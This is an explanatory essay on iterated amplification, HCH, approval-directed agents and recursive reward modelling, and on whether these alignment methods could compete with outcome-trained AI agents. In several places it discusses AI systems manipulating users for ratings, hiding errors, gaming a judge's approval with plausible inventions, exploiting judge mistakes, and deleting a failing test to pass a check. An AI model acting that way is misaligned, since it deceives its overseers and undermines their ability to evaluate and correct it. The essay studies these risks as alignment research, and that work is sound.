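# Can amplification-based question answering compete as a general-purpose task solver?

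## What is amplification-based question answering, and what must it compete with?

Amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems on tasks that a person can neither demonstrate nor grade without help. A human answers questions with help from several copies of the model being trained. The developer then trains the model to give the same answers on its own, and the improved model helps the human answer harder questions. The method comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their operators want. Paul Christiano described its central ideas in essays from 2016 onward and tested a first version with colleagues at OpenAI in 2018.

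Few people would use a safe method that produces a weak system. Much of the debate about amplification has therefore been about whether a system trained this way could compete with one whose developer cared only about results.

### Tasks without a training signal

Training a model requires some way to tell good output from bad. In Go, a program can do this by applying the rules to determine who won. For labelling photographs or driving, people demonstrate the right behaviour or rate the model's. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) describe a further class of tasks as "beyond human scale", including setting economic policy, advancing science, designing a transit system and managing the security of a large computer network. No single person can do such a task, or understand enough of it to judge someone else's attempt.

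The effects of an economic policy take years to show up in growth figures, which is too slow for a learner that needs a great many corrections. Developers tend to use a proxy instead, a quick measurement that usually correlates with the real aim. Christiano and colleagues gave the example of user-reported satisfaction as a proxy for long-term benefit to society. The two may well correlate at first, but a system that maximises reported satisfaction hard enough may end up maintaining false appearances or manipulating users into giving high ratings. Amplification is an attempt to get a signal for such tasks without a proxy, by giving the human more help as the model improves.

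### Amplify, distil, repeat

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) uses Amp(M) to mean the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M. In the usual version, the human splits the question into sub-questions, gives each to a copy of M, and composes an answer from the replies. The human and the copies of M together make up the amplified human. This procedure is slow because every answer takes a person's time and several calls to the model. Distillation removes the delay by training a model on questions and the answers Amp(M) gave, so that it produces those answers directly. Hubinger calls the scheme imitative amplification because the model is trained at every stage to imitate the amplified human's answers.

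The question "Which dissolves best in water: table salt, table sugar or baking soda?" can illustrate the loop. It extends an example in *Capability amplification* (Christiano, 2019, as paulfchristiano) that has only salt and sugar and a single round. Suppose the starting model, M₀, can supply single facts but cannot compare anything, and the human knows nothing about solubility and has time for three sub-questions.

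In round one, the human can't answer the three-way question because it takes too many sub-questions, one about how to measure solubility and three about the amounts. She can compare salt with sugar, which takes only three sub-questions. She asks M₀ how to quantify solubility, and it replies that she can measure how much of the substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. She then asks how much salt dissolves in a litre (360 grams) and how much sugar does (2 kilograms), and writes down that sugar is about six times more soluble. The developer collects many such comparisons, including sugar with baking soda, and trains M₁ to give them directly.

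In round two the human returns to the three-way question, now with copies of M₁. She asks whether salt or sugar is more soluble, and then whether sugar or baking soda is. Both replies name sugar, so she can answer sugar with one sub-question left. Training on answers like this one gives M₂, which can rank three substances on its own. A human with M₂ can then take on questions in which such a ranking is only one step. She knows no more chemistry than she did at the start, but she can now delegate more of the work in each sub-question.

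The gain compounds. Suppose that M₀ gives no help at all and that the human asks k sub-questions each time. M₁ then approximates one human, M₂ approximates a human who consults k others, and Mₙ approximates a team of

1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹

people. The team grows exponentially while the work of producing one training answer stays the same: one human, k sub-questions, one call to a distilled model for each. Without distillation, every sub-question would set off its own tree of further sub-questions, and the cost would grow as fast as the team. The sum assumes that each model copies the amplified human perfectly. A real one makes errors, and these enter the next round as wrong replies to sub-questions.

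Christiano and colleagues use the decomposition only to generate training data. The finished model contains no such team and may reach its answers quite differently, including by shortcuts that treat a problem as a whole. The researchers consider this flexibility important because solving the parts of an interesting problem separately is often much less efficient than solving the whole problem at once.

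Their implementation also runs four processes at once instead of proceeding in rounds. In the first, the human answers some questions with the model's help, and the program records her decisions. In the second, another model learns from these records to imitate her, choosing sub-questions and combining replies. In the third, this second model answers many more questions with the main model's help, and in the fourth, the main model trains on the results. At the start, the main model's replies are random and useless, so it can only learn what the human can answer alone. Once it has learned those simple answers, she can use its help to give slightly better ones, so the answers it trains on keep improving. The 2018 experiments ran this process on small algorithmic puzzles, with a hand-written program in place of the human.

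The amplification loop resembles the one behind AlphaZero, the program that mastered Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. AlphaZero uses a slow search through possible moves to improve on its network's first guess, then trains the network to make the improved move directly. Wins and losses guide AlphaZero's search, but amplification has no outside score. The human implicitly sets the standard for a good answer by choosing sub-questions and combining the replies. Amplification can therefore be used on tasks that have no score. There is reason to doubt that it can keep up on tasks with a reliable score, because a rival that uses the score can correct mistakes that no human noticed.

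### HCH, the limit of perfect imitation

If distillation were perfect and the rounds went on forever, the model would settle at a point where another round changes nothing, so that M = Amp(M). Christiano calls this limit HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". Christiano (2018, as paulfchristiano), in *Humans Consulting HCH*, describes it through a man called Hugh, who has a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on without end.

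Nobody can run HCH itself. A tree of limited depth is possible in principle, but the work required grows quickly. In the discussion under Christiano's essay, a reader proposed a version with ten levels, ten queries per person and one day of thinking for each, which comes to about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years. Christiano guessed that this would be roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, and added that most people were less optimistic. HCH has no lowest level, so in *Capability amplification* he calls the limiting policy uncomputable, though it can be defined in a sentence or two. Training does not get around this because, as Hubinger points out, imitation reaches HCH only in the limit of a perfect predictor over all possible inputs, which would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time.

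The definition is also somewhat loose. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, no copy ever does any work. The chain ends only if each Hugh answers what he can and passes on smaller questions than the one he received. Christiano conceded that when the chain does not end, more than one set of answers can satisfy the definition, and if some are bad, someone has to rule them out.

HCH is still useful as a bound. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* uses it to find the method's limits by asking what the human could do if she could delegate to copies of herself. If an unlimited tree of these copies could not plan a good transit system, imitating the tree more closely would not help.

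Any system a developer can build will depend on a real learning algorithm and can be no more capable than that algorithm. Christiano considered one variant that predicts what the consulting human would say and another that maximises her evaluation, which is the idea behind approval-based amplification. His intuition was that the maximising variant could probably match its underlying learner's capability and the predicting variant probably could not. He gave no argument for this and said he did not know whether to expect a match at all. If his intuition is right, imitative amplification would be less capable than its underlying learner even if it worked as planned.

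### The unaligned benchmark and the alignment tax

Amplification has to match the unaligned benchmark, the system a developer would get by training directly for task performance without regard to alignment. The further an aligned system falls short of this benchmark, the more tempted every developer is to give up on alignment and take a chance, particularly when competitors seem ready to do the same. In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano therefore stated his goal as finding, for each powerful AI technique, an aligned counterpart that works nearly as well. For the time being, he was trying to compete only with reinforcement learning, both in its plain form and with AlphaZero-style planning. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out actions and training strengthens those that earn reward.

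The closest present-day equivalent is outcome-based training, which is reinforcement learning on a measured result such as passed tests. The match is only approximate because the agents that companies sell have also had some safety training, so their scores may understate what a developer with no interest in safety could achieve.

The shortfall is the alignment tax, which EA Forum's *alignment tax* defines as the additional cost of making AI aligned, relative to unaligned AI. It can be measured as the performance the aligned system lacks when both developers spend the same, or as the extra money or time it takes to match the unaligned system's performance. According to LessWrong's *alignment tax*, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system if the tax is zero, while at the maximum tax the aligned system loses all its performance and the choice is between an unaligned system and none.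 The real figure presumably lies in between. Developers might accept the tax through persuasion or coordination, or researchers might find ways to lower it, which is what amplification attempts to do.

Hubinger assesses the training method and the finished system separately, because a system can be excellent and still arrive too late or cost too much, which a single figure for the tax would hide. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the training method without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system would do what people want advanced AI to do, such as fill the economic roles they expect it to fill.

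Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, instead calls a system performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks as well as competing systems, cost-competitive if it is no more expensive to build or operate, and date-competitive if it can be ready sooner, or not much later.

Kokotajlo and Hubinger mean nearly the same thing by "performance", although Kokotajlo compares a system with its rivals and Hubinger compares it with the uses people have in mind. Hubinger's training competitiveness covers Kokotajlo's date and the part of his cost that comes from building the system, because a team can lose its lead by running out of time or money. Operating cost has no clear place in Hubinger's scheme. It fits best under performance, since a system too expensive to run will not fill many economic roles. Operating cost matters quite a lot for amplification. A distilled model answers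 in one go, at about the price of any model of its size, whereas a developer who wanted the better answers of Amp(M) in daily use would pay for every sub-question and for the human or her stand-in.

Whether date, cost or performance matters most depends on the contest. Kokotajlo thought amplification was more competitive on date than on cost or performance. He imagined a world in which the first project past a certain threshold improves so fast that it wins. A rival system with twice the capability at half the price would lose there if it came 100 days later. If AI agents instead take over the economy gradually, across decades, the date hardly matters, and the designs that spread are those with the best mix of performance and cost. In a long political struggle, performance matters most because shrewd advice decides the outcome, and a high price is tolerable.

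### The bar in late 2026

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, rates agents by their time horizon, the length of task (in the time a human expert would need) that an agent completes about half the time. In March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours on software tasks for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five hours for its predecessor, released two and a half months earlier. The estimate is rough, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of METR's tasks were long enough. Newer figures from real work are lower. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks of two to four hours on their own in October, up from 23 percent in March, and 35 percent of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13 percent. These figures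 suggest a time horizon of a few hours at most in OpenAI's own research, well below METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, attributes such gaps to benchmarks, because tests that a machine can score favour cut-and-dried tasks and real work is messier. The two measures cover different tasks and models, so they do not directly contradict each other, but the lower one is closer to what an employer would see. Even so, the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, so amplification-based question answering must compete with agents that are improving quickly.

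The models that amplification must compete with are also better at some tasks than others. METR published new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added longer and more open-ended tasks, and the models did worse where the work called for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the solution, and it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. OpenAI has reported similar weaknesses in its agents. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly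 half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists research judgement and planning experiments among them, and notes that work that looks finished can still need substantial correction. Christiano and colleagues proposed amplification for roughly this kind of task. If it can compete with outcome-based training, it is more likely to do so here than in programming.

### Good answers and finished jobs

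Imitative amplification produces a system that answers questions. How good its answers are depends on what HCH could do and how closely a trained model can approximate it. According to Hubinger, the method should be competitive as long as the humans who supply the training data can always break a task they cannot solve into easier ones.

A system that answers questions well may still not be able to do every job for which people want an agent. Repairing a large program takes hours of action, and after each step the agent has to take in what happened and choose the next. Other jobs involve little that anybody could put into words. Hubinger expected imitating human language to be competitive for highly cognitive work, such as general decision-making, but not for fine motor control. A general-purpose agent must also handle all the tasks with checkable results, where outcome-based training gets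 its signal easily and amplification has no obvious advantage. An amplified system might therefore give excellent advice on a transit network and still lose most of the market to an agent that writes better code. Bad answers, however, would be a reason to doubt the agent too, because the usual way to turn a question answerer into an agent is to train it on the amplified human's ratings of its actions. If she cannot answer questions about a task well, there is less reason to trust her ratings of the work.

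## How does a question answerer become an agent that carries out tasks?

A developer can turn a question answerer into an agent by asking it about every choice of action. The developer can ask for the action itself ("What should be done next?") or ask how good a possible action would be. Christiano worked out the second version, in which the answerer rates actions, in 2014, before his essays on amplification, as an alternative to giving a machine a goal.

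### The approval-directed agent

Take Hugh, the man from the definition of HCH, and an agent called Arthur. Before it acts, Arthur estimates the rating that Hugh would give each available action if he considered it at length. It then takes the action with the highest expected rating. If s is the situation and V(s, a) is Hugh's rating of action a after reflection, Arthur picks

a* = argmaxₐ E[V(s, a)],

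where E averages over Arthur's uncertainty about what Hugh would say. Hugh doesn't have to rate anything at the time. Arthur works from a prediction, which it can improve whenever Hugh does supply a rating.

A chess program with the goal of winning looks for moves that are actually good, including ones no human understands, while Arthur looks for moves that Hugh would think are good. Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both of them, so Christiano concluded that the quality of Arthur's decisions is limited by whichever of the two is less able.

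He accepted this cap partly because mistakes in the set-up should do less harm. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur does sloppy work and Hugh will probably notice, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to hide the error. The argument fails if Hugh's careless ratings happen to favour actions that conceal the problem. Judging an action also takes far less knowledge than judging a whole future. Suppose Arthur must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Hugh only needs to work out which box is more likely to hold it, given Arthur's evidence and at least as much thought as Arthur can give the matter.

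Hugh's ratings must still reflect how bad a mistake would be, as well as which action is best. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so Arthur drives. If Hugh instead rates a safe crossing 1, a fatal one 0 and the detour 0.995 in either case, driving still has an expected rating of 0.99 but the detour has 0.995, so Arthur takes the detour.

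If Hugh, the overseer, rated the agent Arthur's actions without help, Hugh's ability would limit Arthur's, and Arthur would be useless for tasks beyond human scale. Amplification can raise this limit when it is used to produce ratings instead of answers. A weak overseer who thinks for a long time can judge an agent slightly smarter than himself, and copies of that agent can then help him judge the next one.

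### Asking what to do next

The simplest agent needs no training beyond imitative amplification. A short program sends the model the goal, a record of everything that has happened, and a question about what to do next. The program carries out the reply, such as a command to open a file, adds the result to the record, and repeats the process. Today's coding agents use much the same loop, although their developers train the models differently.

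All the optimisation happens in training, when the developer pushes the model's answers towards those of the amplified human, and none happens in the loop itself. Training optimises one answer at a time and never adjusts the model for what happens after somebody follows its advice, so future consequences affect an answer only as far as the human thought about them. If the imitation were perfect, the agent would at every step do whatever HCH recommended.

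The same model can also serve as an approval-directed agent. In Christiano's version, the program estimates how Hugh would rate each candidate action from 0 to 1 if he understood the situation and had a few hours to think. It then picks the action with the highest expected rating. This helps when a person can recognise a good action but couldn't have thought of it, though someone, or the model, still has to propose the candidates.

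HCH is not strictly a question answerer, because each person in the tree reads some text and writes back whatever she thinks best to send, which may not answer the question. If the program asks for the next command in a repair and she realises that the repair would hide evidence of a fraud, she may well send a warning. She may also believe that her client has asked the wrong question and that the answer to a different one would be far more valuable. A faithful imitation of her would then send that answer instead.

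The developer could reject any reply that is not a valid command, but this would not change the aims of the human answering. She might choose a command that writes her warning to a log file. The developer could also instruct the humans who produce the training data to stick to the task. That would probably work for routine jobs, but it weakens the usual reason for trusting HCH, which is that it does what a sensible person would do. A sensible person sometimes refuses a task. Customers who want an obedient tool would choose different instructions from those who want good judgement.

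### Training an actor on the amplified human's ratings

Approval-based amplification moves the search for good actions into training. As Hubinger defines it, the developer trains a model M to maximise the approval of Amp(M), a human assisted by copies of M. In each round, M proposes actions, the assisted human rates them, and training makes the highly rated actions more likely. The improved model then proposes actions and assists the human in the next round.

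An agent might have to repair an online shop's payment program, which charges some customers twice. One automated test sends the same order twice and checks for a single charge, but it fails. After reading the test and the payment function, the agent proposes three actions. The judge doesn't know the program. For each action, she splits "How good is this?" into smaller questions and puts each one to a copy of the model that is given only the relevant lines.

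| Candidate action | Sub-questions and the helpers' replies | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the failing test | Does the test check something customers need? *Yes, that a repeated order costs them nothing extra.* Would the program still charge twice? *Yes.* | 0.05 |
| Ignore any second order from the same customer within ten seconds | Would this stop the double charge? *Yes, in the test.* Could it block an order that a customer meant to place? *Yes, someone who buys two gift cards in quick succession would get one.* | 0.40 |
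| List every place in the program that calls the payment function | Could this damage anything? *No, it only reads files.* Do we know the cause yet? *No. Both charges carry the same order number, so something may be sending the order again.* | 0.85 |

A common training rule compares each action's rating with the average, here 0.43. Listing the calls was rated 0.42 above average, so training makes that action considerably more likely in similar situations. Ignoring the second order was rated 0.03 below average, so its likelihood hardly changes. Deleting the test was rated 0.38 below average, so it becomes much less likely. After many such rounds, the agent no longer needs the judge at every step, because training has taught it to choose the actions she would rate highest, such as listing the calls.

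Suppose the list includes a routine that resends an order whenever the bank is slow to reply. The agent proposes new actions, and the judge gives 0.95 to a change that makes the bank refuse a second charge with the same order number. The search that led to this repair receives no share of the 0.95. Its own reward was 0.85, and it was that high only because the judge could see beforehand that searching was worthwhile. This is myopic training, in which the horizon is one action and any foresight has to come from the judge. MONA, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2025, also combines myopic training with a judge who looks ahead.

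Researchers still call this reinforcement learning, although the usual difficulty of linking a late reward to an early action has mostly gone. Some of that difficulty remains within each action, because the model writes a command or an explanation word by word, the judge rates the whole, and training has to work out which words deserved the rating. Christiano kept the name because the developer still needs standard reinforcement-learning techniques for this. The developer also cannot take the derivative of a human judgement. In imitation, the developer can calculate directly how to change the model to make the target answer more probable, whereas with ratings the model has to try outputs and see how they score.

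Myopia may even improve the answers. Hubinger points out that a model that optimized for later effects might give simpler, less useful replies, because a human who reads simple replies is easier to predict. He also suggests that developers could use a check for myopia to obtain approval-directed agents. The check matters because an agent with a history of high ratings may have learned an aim other than approval that happened to score well in training.

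### Why the limit is not HCH

HCH, the limit of imitative amplification, contains only humans. Approval-based amplification does not converge to the output HCH would rate highest, because the judge's helpers have been through the same training as the actor.

Write R(a; M) for the rating that a human gives to output a when she consults model M. If training succeeds perfectly in every round, then for any given situation

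Mₙ = argmaxₐ R(a; Mₙ₋₁).

The newest model produces the output that a human would rate highest if she could consult the previous model. Her rating depends on that model's replies to her sub-questions. The previous model gives the replies that a human would rate highest if she could consult the model before it, and so on down to the oldest. The full process forms a tree in which humans alternate with models, and each model maximises the approval of the human below it.

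The judge asked whether ignoring a second order could harm a customer. In HCH, another person looks into the question and writes down what he finds, which may be that he can't think of a case. In the approval tree, the judge receives whichever text the model could write that would score best with the human one level down. That text could describe the gift-card case, which the person in HCH would have missed. It could also be a plausible invention, if the human one level down can't check it.

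Hubinger therefore thinks that the approval tree could be more or less capable than HCH. If people are much better at recognising good ideas than at having them, it should be more capable, because the models can supply arguments that no human would have produced. If the models learn approval gaming, it could be less capable, because their bad ideas will degrade the advice that the ratings above them depend on. It is also harder to argue that the approval tree is safe. A developer has some control over what a group of humans does, whereas the approval tree contains an arbitrary trained model at every level, each trained to win approval from a different subtree.

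A developer can recover HCH as the limit by changing what the rating means. The human first decides how she would have answered, then looks at the model's output and rates how close it is to her answer. The highest-rated output is then the one she would have given, so M = Amp(M) again. But a persuasive output might change her view of what counts as close. Even if the procedure works, it gives up the main advantage of approval, because an idea better than hers would be rated lower for being different.

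### Building the judge first

Another way to keep the models out of the judge's tree is to train in two stages. The developer first runs imitative amplification until the model approximates HCH as well as it can. She then freezes this model, uses it as the judge, and trains a separate actor by reinforcement learning to produce whatever the judge rates highest.

The actor maximises HCH's approval, or the best available prediction of it. In the ideal case, it produces whichever of its possible outputs HCH would rate highest. It can still optimise one action at a time if the judge rates each step separately and training gives each step credit only for its own rating. The only maximiser in the tree is at the top, with only humans below it. When the judge asks whether the ten-second rule could harm a customer, a simulated colleague with nothing to gain by pleasing anyone answers.

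The actor can still find a better repair than any human would have suggested, so this arrangement keeps part of the advantage of approval, but it loses the part that came from better helpers. A judge that can only predict what people would say may not recognize why an unusual repair works, and may give it a low rating. The design also has every weakness of imitation at the first stage, when the judge has to be good before the actor has learned anything. If the judge is fixed, an actor that finds an error in its ratings can exploit it until somebody retrains the judge.

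### Rating the whole job

All the ratings so far apply to single actions, so the judge must be able to tell a good step from a bad one before the task is finished. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes that the user instead judge what the agent achieved. The user watches stretches of the agent's behaviour and gives feedback on them. A reward model learns to predict this feedback, and reinforcement learning trains the agent to maximise the total predicted reward over the whole stretch. The user doesn't have to comment on every action, which would be impractical for agents that need weeks of practice.

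Their argument is about credit assignment, the problem of working out which of many past actions brought about a result, such as which moves won a game of Go. Feedback on single actions leaves this problem to the user, who must already know roughly how to do the task well, and Leike and colleagues argue that an agent which follows such guidance will not usually become strongly superhuman. If the user judges only results, the agent has to work out which actions helped. In the payment example, the user might see the complete session, from the search to the finished repair, and approve of it. The agent then discovers that sessions with an early search tend to end better, whether or not anyone expected this. The objection is weaker against an amplified judge than against an unaided one, because her helpers may know things about the task that she doesn't, though how much weaker depends on how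 good the helpers are.

The recursive version of reward modelling trains a series of agents to handle results that are too complex for the user to judge alone. The user trains the first agent, A₁, without help. At step k, agent Aₖ₋₁ helps her evaluate the results of Aₖ, for example by summarising data or solving a part of the problem that she has split off. Leike and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every training signal would take too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Each assistant has a narrower task than writing the novel, and the user can train it in the same way. They call the scheme an instance of iterated amplification, with reward modelling in place of imitation.

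They compare its reach to formulas in logic. An unaided user can train an agent on problems of the form

∃x φ(x),

where the agent proposes a solution x and the user checks that it has the property φ. One assistant extends this to

∃x ∀y φ(x, y).

Suppose a user wants a repair to the payment program that leads to one charge for any sequence of clicks by a customer. She can check one sequence, but she can't go through them all. If an assistant searches for the most troublesome sequence, she only has to check that one. Every further assistant adds another layer of "there is" or "for all". Mathematicians can write almost any statement they care about with a finite number of these layers, so the scheme could in principle cover a very wide range of tasks.

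The comparison assumes that the assistants make no mistakes. Leike and colleagues leave open whether one agent's errors grow as they pass into the next agent's training. They also require the user to have every aspect of the result assessed, because the agent may do anything with an aspect that nobody assessed. For example, if no assistant looks at a novel's dialogue, it may be dreadful. They suggest letting one agent propose how to divide the evaluation and another look for what the division leaves out.

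The ideal limit is again a tree of humans and models, but each model now maximises, over the whole task, the reward that perfect reward modelling would extract from the human below it. Hubinger expects this to teach long-term strategies that the approval of single steps would never encourage. He also warns that models optimising for more than their own next answer might have different objectives for the final output and compete to influence it, which would hurt performance as well as safety.

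### Why Christiano and Ought moved from imitation to approval

By late 2019 Christiano had shifted his attention from imitative to approval-based amplification. So had Ought, a research organisation founded to test whether many people who each think briefly about a small part of a problem can match one person who thinks for a long time. The main reason was that every round of amplification makes the amplified human more capable, while the model that has to imitate her stays the same size. Eventually the model can't do what she does, and telling it to come as close as possible is no longer helpful.

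Christiano illustrated the problem with imitation using the example of a robot that learns to stack blocks from a human. The human stacks the blocks 95 percent of the time and otherwise just pushes them around. The robot is clumsier, and when it tries to stack the blocks, it knocks the tower over, which the human never does. It can copy the pushing exactly, so if it is rewarded for resembling the human, it may just push the blocks around. If it were rewarded for the human's approval instead, it would build the tallest tower it could.

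For blocks, the developer might find a better measure of similarity that treats a short tower as close to a tall one. Nobody has an equally good measure for text. An imitator of the payment expert can match her vocabulary and the length of her reports but get the one important line wrong. A modest repair that works can get a higher rating than such an imitation. This somewhat supports Christiano's earlier intuition that the maximising variant would lose less of its underlying learner's capability than the predicting one.

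The case isn't conclusive. A good enough statistical imitator should learn everything the human does that is within its capacity, and more data would fix many of the blocks robot's problems. The amplified human could also teach at the model's level, raising the difficulty until the model stops learning and then trying another explanation. But holding back for the model's sake would also limit what it can learn from her, which would sacrifice some of the capability that amplification was meant to add.

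Ratings may also make better use of human time. Evaluating an answer is generally easier than producing one, so Hubinger thinks approval could provide a richer signal than a simple measure of distance. But he adds that a powerful language model might compute a distance that is just as informative. William Saunders, who worked on amplification at Ought, said experiments with people were also easier to run with approval, because of the size of the trees a task needed and because Ought could bring in experts who knew the whole tree.

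Christiano also believed that any competitive system would have to search through many actions after training for the one with the highest estimated value, because this is a good algorithm. If so, a developer who avoids search during training only postpones its dangers. The opposing view is that it matters who conducts the search. An overseer who decides to search knows the situation, and can limit how many alternatives she considers or exclude a kind that might mislead her. Reinforcement learning searches without that knowledge, under restrictions that the developer fixed in advance for every case. Christiano called one such restriction, a penalty that keeps the trained model near an attempted imitation of the overseer, tricky but possibly helpful.

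Saunders doubted that the two methods were as distinct as their definitions suggest. A human in an HCH tree can ask for many candidate answers and choose the one that other humans rate highest. A model that imitates the tree then reproduces a search for approval, with the same risks. The designers could forbid such searches, but Saunders thought it might take a lot of work to write a prohibition that still left the system highly capable.

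Saunders worried most about problems that the tree can't solve without this kind of search, and his example was finding better ways to decompose problems. An imitator learns to divide problems the way people do. If a better way exists that nobody uses, it never appears in the training data, and Saunders did not see how imitative amplification could find it without a search guided by approval. A model trained on ratings can try an unfamiliar division and keep it if the judge approves of the result. This could matter more than the quality of any single answer for an agent that has to work through a program too large for anyone to read. Saunders still preferred imitation wherever people could solve a problem by decomposition alone, and wanted approval only for the rest.

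## Can hard tasks be broken into parts that people can judge?

Amplification only helps with a task that somebody can divide. In the imitative form, the human has to find useful sub-questions before the copies of the model can contribute anything. In the approval-based form, she has to divide the question of whether an action is good, as the judge of the payment program did. In either form, if she can't divide the question, she is hardly more capable with the copies than without them.

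### The factored cognition hypothesis

Factored cognition is the hypothesis that people can split hard thinking into small pieces and give each piece to someone who sees little of the whole. Ought's *Progress update* (2018) describes a project to test this on difficult questions. In Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, each worker has 15 minutes, and the tasks range from explaining why a character in a book acted as he did to writing a paper that substantially advances the field of language processing. Nobody can write such a paper in 15 minutes, so the hypothesis requires that many 15-minute contributions can be combined to produce it.

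Some tasks can clearly be broken into parts that people can judge. A worker who has to multiply 351 by 5,019 can ask one colleague for 300 × 5,019 and another for 51 × 5,019. She adds their replies, 1,505,700 and 255,969, and gets 1,761,669. Neither colleague needs to know what their answer will be used for.

Large inputs require another technique, because a worker asked to sort a million entries can't even read them all in 15 minutes. Ought proposes pointers, which are labels for pieces of data that a worker can pass on without opening. A worker summarising a book might read the first few sentences and give a colleague a pointer to the rest.

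Approval-based amplification needs somewhat less factoring than imitative amplification. An agent can find a repair through a hunch that nobody can explain, as long as the judge can break down the question of whether the repair works. In imitative amplification, the human whose answers the model imitates must also break down the search for the repair. In both cases, as Hubinger notes, the people who break down the tasks can be trained to do this.

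### The case for splitting

Christiano and colleagues consider the choice between two designs for a city's transit system. The human asks which design is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. She can divide the cost into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. A helper working on construction can look for comparable projects and ask how this one differs, without seeing a passenger forecast. Somebody still has to decide how to weigh faster journeys against damage to a neighbourhood. The researchers hope the model will learn such value judgements along with the facts.

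The team doesn't have to be efficient for the model to learn from its answers. Ten copies working together might do only 10 percent better than one copy alone, but if every round of training brought that improvement, seven rounds would almost double the model's performance. Christiano and colleagues also expect copies to be easier to coordinate than employees. Copies have no office politics, and they can work one after another when a task can't be done in parallel. Human organisations lack these advantages and still often do much better than individuals.

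But a team that slightly outperforms its members is enough only to start the process. To compete, the model has to keep improving until it reaches the unaligned benchmark. That depends on whether the human can keep finding useful sub-questions as the tasks get harder, which the transit example doesn't show.

### What the complexity results prove

Complexity theory is one way to study how far a team of limited workers could get if nothing went wrong. It sorts problems by how quickly the work grows with the problem's size. For problems in the class P, the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length, so computers can often solve large cases. For problems in NP, such as completing a huge Sudoku grid, a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly, but finding one may take far longer.

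The proofs represent the human as a program that can solve any problem in P and nothing harder, and they assume the model is perfect at whatever its training rewards. The theorist then asks which problems the human could trust such a model to answer correctly.

In his 2020 overview, Hubinger reported that approval-based amplification and recursive reward modelling reach the complexity class NP. Debate with cross-examination, in which two models argue before a judge and can question earlier versions of each other, reaches the much larger class NEXP. He thought this suggested that debate might perform significantly better, though the practical difference could be very small. He soon revised amplification's complexity class upward, first in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) and again in *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020). The current results are listed below.

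| Method | Proven reach | What the class contains |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of an unaided human | P | Problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows moderately |
| Basic debate | PSPACE | Problems that need a moderate amount of memory, however long they take |
| Imitative amplification with short messages, approval-based amplification, recursive reward modelling | EXP | Problems whose steps may double, or worse, with every added symbol |
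| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP | Problems whose solutions take that many steps merely to check |
| Imitative amplification with pointers | R | Every problem that some program eventually answers correctly |

These are all lower bounds, so a method might reach further than anyone has proved.

The proof for EXP uses a simple decomposition. Take a program that needs 2ⁿ steps on an input of length n, and run it on a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes one cell of a long tape at a time. A worker could not follow the whole run, but she can answer the question "What does cell j contain after step i?" She asks a few colleagues what the machine was doing and what the nearby cells contained after step i − 1, then applies the machine's rule once. The colleagues answer by asking about step i − 2, and so on back to the start, where the input supplies the answer. The questions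 stay short because a number as large as 2ⁿ takes only about n binary digits to write. To solve the original problem, the worker at the top asks what state the machine was in at the end.

This worker must already have the program. The proof shows that a team of people with small tasks could run any program of a certain kind, but there is no known program for setting good economic policy. Ought similarly observes that pointers let a team carry out any computation if each worker performs one step. Presumably this includes whatever computation a brilliant economist's brain performs. But the team would still have to find that computation, and factored cognition is largely a claim about whether people can find it.

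The results also depend on perfect models. For a run of 2⁴⁰ steps, the question about the last step depends on a chain of about a trillion questions about earlier steps. Each round of amplification extends the chain by one level, so this decomposition would take about a trillion rounds of training with no mistakes. A reader of Hubinger's proofs objected that physical machines presumably can't solve problems outside P in a reasonable time, so no trained model will match the perfect one in the proofs.

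P is a poor description of a person too. People can solve small NP-complete puzzles, which belong to a class of problems as hard as anything in NP, but nobody can multiply a trillion numbers by hand, even though that problem is in P. Complexity classes describe how work grows with the size of a problem, while a person has a fixed amount of time and attention.

The place of approval-based amplification in the table is also less informative than it looks, because the proof in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* has the human rate outputs by their closeness to her own answer. This turns approval back into imitation, so the proof doesn't show whether ideas that only the model would have had make the system better. The results are still a useful check, because a scheme that failed even with perfect models would have little chance with real ones.

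### What gets lost between the parts

Hubinger names flashes of insight as a possible obstacle. After months with a problem, a mathematician may see the right construction and be unable to say which question led to it. If trees of humans can't reproduce such moments, and the most valuable work requires them, imitative amplification will fall short however well it is trained. A large team might replace some insight with search, with many people proposing constructions and others testing them, but this works only if somebody proposes the right one.

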